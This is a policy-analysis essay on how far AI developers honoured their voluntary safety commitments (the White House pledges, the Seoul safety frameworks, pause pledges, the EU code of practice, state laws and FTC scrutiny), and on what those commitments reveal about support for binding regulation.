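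A score of 1 can also be generous. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A year after the first companies endorsed the commitments, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that several companies offered rewards for finding flaws but excluded important kinds, such as ways of getting round a model's safeguards. The commitments were worded so loosely that these programmes arguably complied. The article also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in a week.

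#### Early and late endorsers

The companies that endorsed the commitments in July 2023 scored 69 per cent on average, and those that endorsed them in September averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues doubt that the first group's extra two months explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. They suggest that the early companies' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

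The gap has more to do with membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, than with the date of endorsement. Six of the seven early endorsers belong to the forum, and those six averaged 74 per cent. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, below the average for the September group. Once forum membership is taken into account, the order in which companies endorsed adds almost no information about their scores.

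The study has no comparison group of companies that did not endorse the commitments, so it cannot show whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour or attracted companies that would have behaved that way anyway. OpenAI, which scored 83 per cent, might have published the same documents without its promise to the White House. A better test would also score each company's disclosures from before July 2023 and include developers outside the 16, such as Mistral and xAI. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should report on their progress six months after a commitment, partly to show whether they changed anything because of it.

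### The frameworks promised in Seoul

One of the Seoul commitments was easier for outsiders to check. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it assesses severe risks from its models and what it will do about them. Under the central terms, companies would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below them (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). According to the law firm Freshfields, details of the thresholds were due before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

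Four more companies endorsed the commitments later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) recorded additions as late as that month. In the newest count, from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), 12 of the 20 endorsers had published a framework by December 2025. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, helped Anthropic develop the first such framework in 2023.

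Eight endorsers had not published a frontier AI safety policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no policy at all: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. Zhang and colleagues count all eight as failing to honour their commitment.

Some of the companies that kept the promise needed to do little to keep it. In the first edition of its survey, in August 2024, METR noted that three of the 16 original endorsers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) already had detailed policies. Of the other 13, seven (54 per cent) had published a framework by December 2025.

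The dates suggest that the promise pushed some of those seven. METR (2025) had already counted 12 frameworks in March 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced more than half of the known frameworks that year, so several appeared within weeks of the Paris deadline. Companies also knew that European rules for general-purpose models would begin to apply in August 2025, so the summit was not their only reason for announcing frameworks.

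#### What the frameworks contain

METR also recorded which elements each framework includes, so its lists can be checked against the wording of the Seoul promise.

| Requirement, added one at a time | Companies that met all so far, of 20 |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | 12 (60%) |
| Set thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 (45%) |
| Gave conditions for halting deployment | 8 (40%) |
| Gave conditions for halting development | 6 (30%) |

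The six are Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Counting published frameworks would thus show twice as much compliance as checking for everything in the table.

These figures don't measure how demanding each element is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who would make the final decision. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 for each criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

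Anthropic scored 80 per cent on the White House commitments and 34 per cent in the study by Stelling and colleagues. The first score was based on whether the company had published evidence of doing what it promised. For the second, the researchers compared its promises with the standards of industries that have managed deadly risks for decades, which they admit is a hard test for such a young field.

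#### Companies that never endorsed

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine leading developers with evidence up to 3 June 2026, allows a small comparison between companies that endorsed the Seoul commitments and companies that did not. Five of the seven endorsers had published a framework, while the other two companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had published none.

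Nationality explains this difference at least as well as endorsement. All five companies with frameworks are American, counting Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to Google. None of the three Chinese companies had a framework, although Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had promised one in Seoul. The French company Mistral had also promised one but had not delivered it.

A company's absence from the Seoul list was poor evidence that it had refused to promise anything. Alibaba and DeepSeek, neither of which was on the list, joined 15 other Chinese companies in December 2024 in endorsing safety commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. These commitments included assessing models before release. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of such assessments.

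### Promises to pause

In the most demanding part of the Seoul commitments, companies promised to stop if they could not make a model safe enough. Anthropic's own policy had committed it to pausing development if its safety measures were inadequate, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. The new version includes recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following them on its own.

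The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. All four companies are among the six whose frameworks had contained every element in the table. The index did not assess the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns, so the low grades in its index partly reflect their standards. But Anthropic's published policy shows the change to its pause commitment, and Zhang and colleagues describe the change the same way.

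#### The companies' reasons

Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem. If one developer stops and its rivals carry on, the dangerous model still gets built, possibly by a less careful company. Anthropic and OpenAI have since argued that developers should be able to slow down or stop work on frontier models if necessary, and the head of Google DeepMind has also spoken in favour of a pause. All of them want the other leading companies, including those in China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. None has offered to pause first, and the proposals do not define what would trigger or end a pause.

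Companies also have a technical reason to revise their policies, since nobody could have known in 2023 which tests and safeguards would work three years later. Stelling and colleagues accept that some discretion may be pragmatic for this reason. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, and not all of the revisions weakened it. In response to its failing grade in the index, Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly, because their customers can add the safety controls they need.

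The competition argument is serious, but Anthropic also had rivals when it made the original promise in 2023, and anyone who relied on that promise could fairly have expected the company to have considered them. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, warned that without fixed thresholds, the replacement could let risk rise gradually without anyone reacting.

Anthropic did act on its policy before changing it. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a threshold for dangerous capabilities, so it strengthened security and protection against misuse, as the policy required. This is some of the better evidence that a company's promise constrained it, although Anthropic might have taken the same precautions without a written rule. Extra safeguards also cost much less than a pause, and there is no comparable case of a company halting a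 frontier model for months because its framework required it.

If no company can pause alone without falling behind competitors, a law that covers all of them would remove much of the problem. The companies' defence of their weaker promises is therefore also an argument for binding rules, at least where those rules cover their main competitors.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that refuse must show this by other means.

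The code makes several of the Seoul promises more exact. A company must divide risks into measurable levels, including at least one that its models have not yet reached, and estimate when they will pass it. It must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

| Company | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Framework by June 2026 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | All |
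| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | All |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | All |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Declined |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | Safety and security chapter only |
| Mistral | No | Yes | No | All |
| Z.ai | No | Yes | No | No public position |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | No public position |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No public position |

(Google endorsed the first two on behalf of Google DeepMind.)

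All four companies that accepted the whole code had endorsed the Seoul commitments, as had three of the five that rejected some or all of it. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, from only nine companies, so endorsement was weak evidence of whether a company would accept the code. Meta endorsed both earlier sets of commitments and published a framework, then declined the code. Mistral accepted the code in full, although it never published the framework it had promised. Mistral is based in the EU and could hardly avoid the Act, so a recognised way of complying may have been worth more to it than to a company with most of its business elsewhere.

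A state that refuses to ratify a treaty escapes the treaty's obligations, but Meta, which refused to sign the code, must still obey the AI Act for any model the Act covers. Its refusal shows that it disliked the code, and perhaps that it expected to find a cheaper way to comply, but not that it intends to break the law.

### California and New York

California was the first American state to make safety frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. Its Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical text and takes effect a year later.

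| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Signed into law | September 2025 | December 2025 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations |

Because of the word "comply," a developer that ignores its own framework in California now risks a fine, whereas before 2026 it risked only criticism. Stelling and colleagues note, though, that nobody yet knows exactly what would count as a violation. A fine of a million dollars is also small for companies that raise billions.

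The reporting rules fill a gap left by the voluntary commitments. At the White House, companies promised to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments. Wang and colleagues found evidence of this for only two of the 16 companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, which had agreed to give a government institute access to their models. Yet OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body. State law now requires it to report critical incidents regardless of its own policies.

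AI companies' first frameworks were voluntary, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that these frameworks informed the rules in the EU, California and New York. This is the best example in AI of non-binding promises supplying the content of binding laws. The promises may not have caused the laws, though, because legislators might have acted anyway and simply copied from them.

Legal force may also lead companies to promise less in their frameworks, because they can be fined for breaking them. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment the month after California's law took effect. It gave a different reason, and the timing doesn't prove that the law was the cause, but the same caution would be expected from Böhmelt and Butkutė's account of democracies and hard treaties. The Future of Life Institute reports that five American developers published fuller frameworks as the European and American deadlines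 approached. During the same period, four of those companies weakened their pause pledges.

### Bills in Congress and a new set of promises

The United States had no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI by December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three main proposals that would each create a regulator able to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

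Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported on 30 September 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had made new promises to the White House by endorsing a four-point plan that includes independent audits and stronger internal controls. Five of the six had also endorsed the 2023 commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks lacked independent oversight, a weakness that audits would address. The plan continues the American policy of self-regulation, and it is too early to know whether the companies will keep their promises.

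### Endorsements compared with lobbying

Within months of the Seoul summit, companies had to take a position on a California bill that would have made similar promises compulsory. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans, and would have let the state sue over severe harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. After amendments, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported it. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

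All five companies had endorsed the Seoul commitments, so an observer could not have used those endorsements to predict which side each would take on the bill. Some of the opposition concerned details such as liability, and a company can sincerely support safety plans while disliking a particular law. But the episode shows that a voluntary promise is weak evidence of a company's attitude to enforcement.

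Anthropic endorsed California's Senate Bill 53, a milder successor to Senate Bill 1047, shortly before the state legislature passed it in 2025. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute still finds a gap between what the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say about safety and the positions their companies take on legislation. It urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to make the two consistent.

AI companies' more recent positions are more favourable to regulation. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reported in September that OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act. Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had proposed the idea in July, comparing the body to the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves.

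OpenAI's support for the bill is stronger evidence than its earlier endorsements, because the bill would create a regulator able to block its products. It is weaker evidence than support for the MONITOR Act would be, which would require approval for every advanced release. A company that expects regulation anyway also has good reason to back a version it can accept. But OpenAI could not have been hoping to escape stricter state rules, at least under the revised text, which leaves them in place.

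### When a voluntary promise becomes a legal matter

A voluntary promise can become legally enforceable without new legislation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can take action against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, even if the company had no duty to make the statement.

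Suppose a company tells its customers that outside experts test every model before release, then releases one without that testing. The commitment was voluntary and the company has broken no AI law, but the FTC could still bring a case, since a hospital that chose the model because of the testing could have been misled. If the company had announced beforehand that it was ending the tests, later customers would have had much weaker grounds for complaint.

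The FTC began an inquiry along these lines in the summer of 2026. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reported that the FTC had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, over possible consumer protection violations. Later that month the FTC ordered Anthropic executives to testify, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). People at other AI companies received similar orders. Anthropic said the inquiry could be expensive and might force it to change how it designs its models.

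A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not a finding that anyone broke the law. The inquiry's subjects overlap with the companies' White House and Seoul commitments, but the reports do not say that it is about those commitments. A case would also depend on what customers were told, and few of them are likely to have read a safety framework.

The wording of a promise affects how easily others can check whether it was kept. In its framework, Google DeepMind writes that if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public, "we aim to share relevant information" with the authorities where this will help safety. It would be difficult to prove that a company never had this aim. Under California's law, a developer "shall report" a critical safety incident within 15 days, and a regulator can check whether the developer met that deadline.
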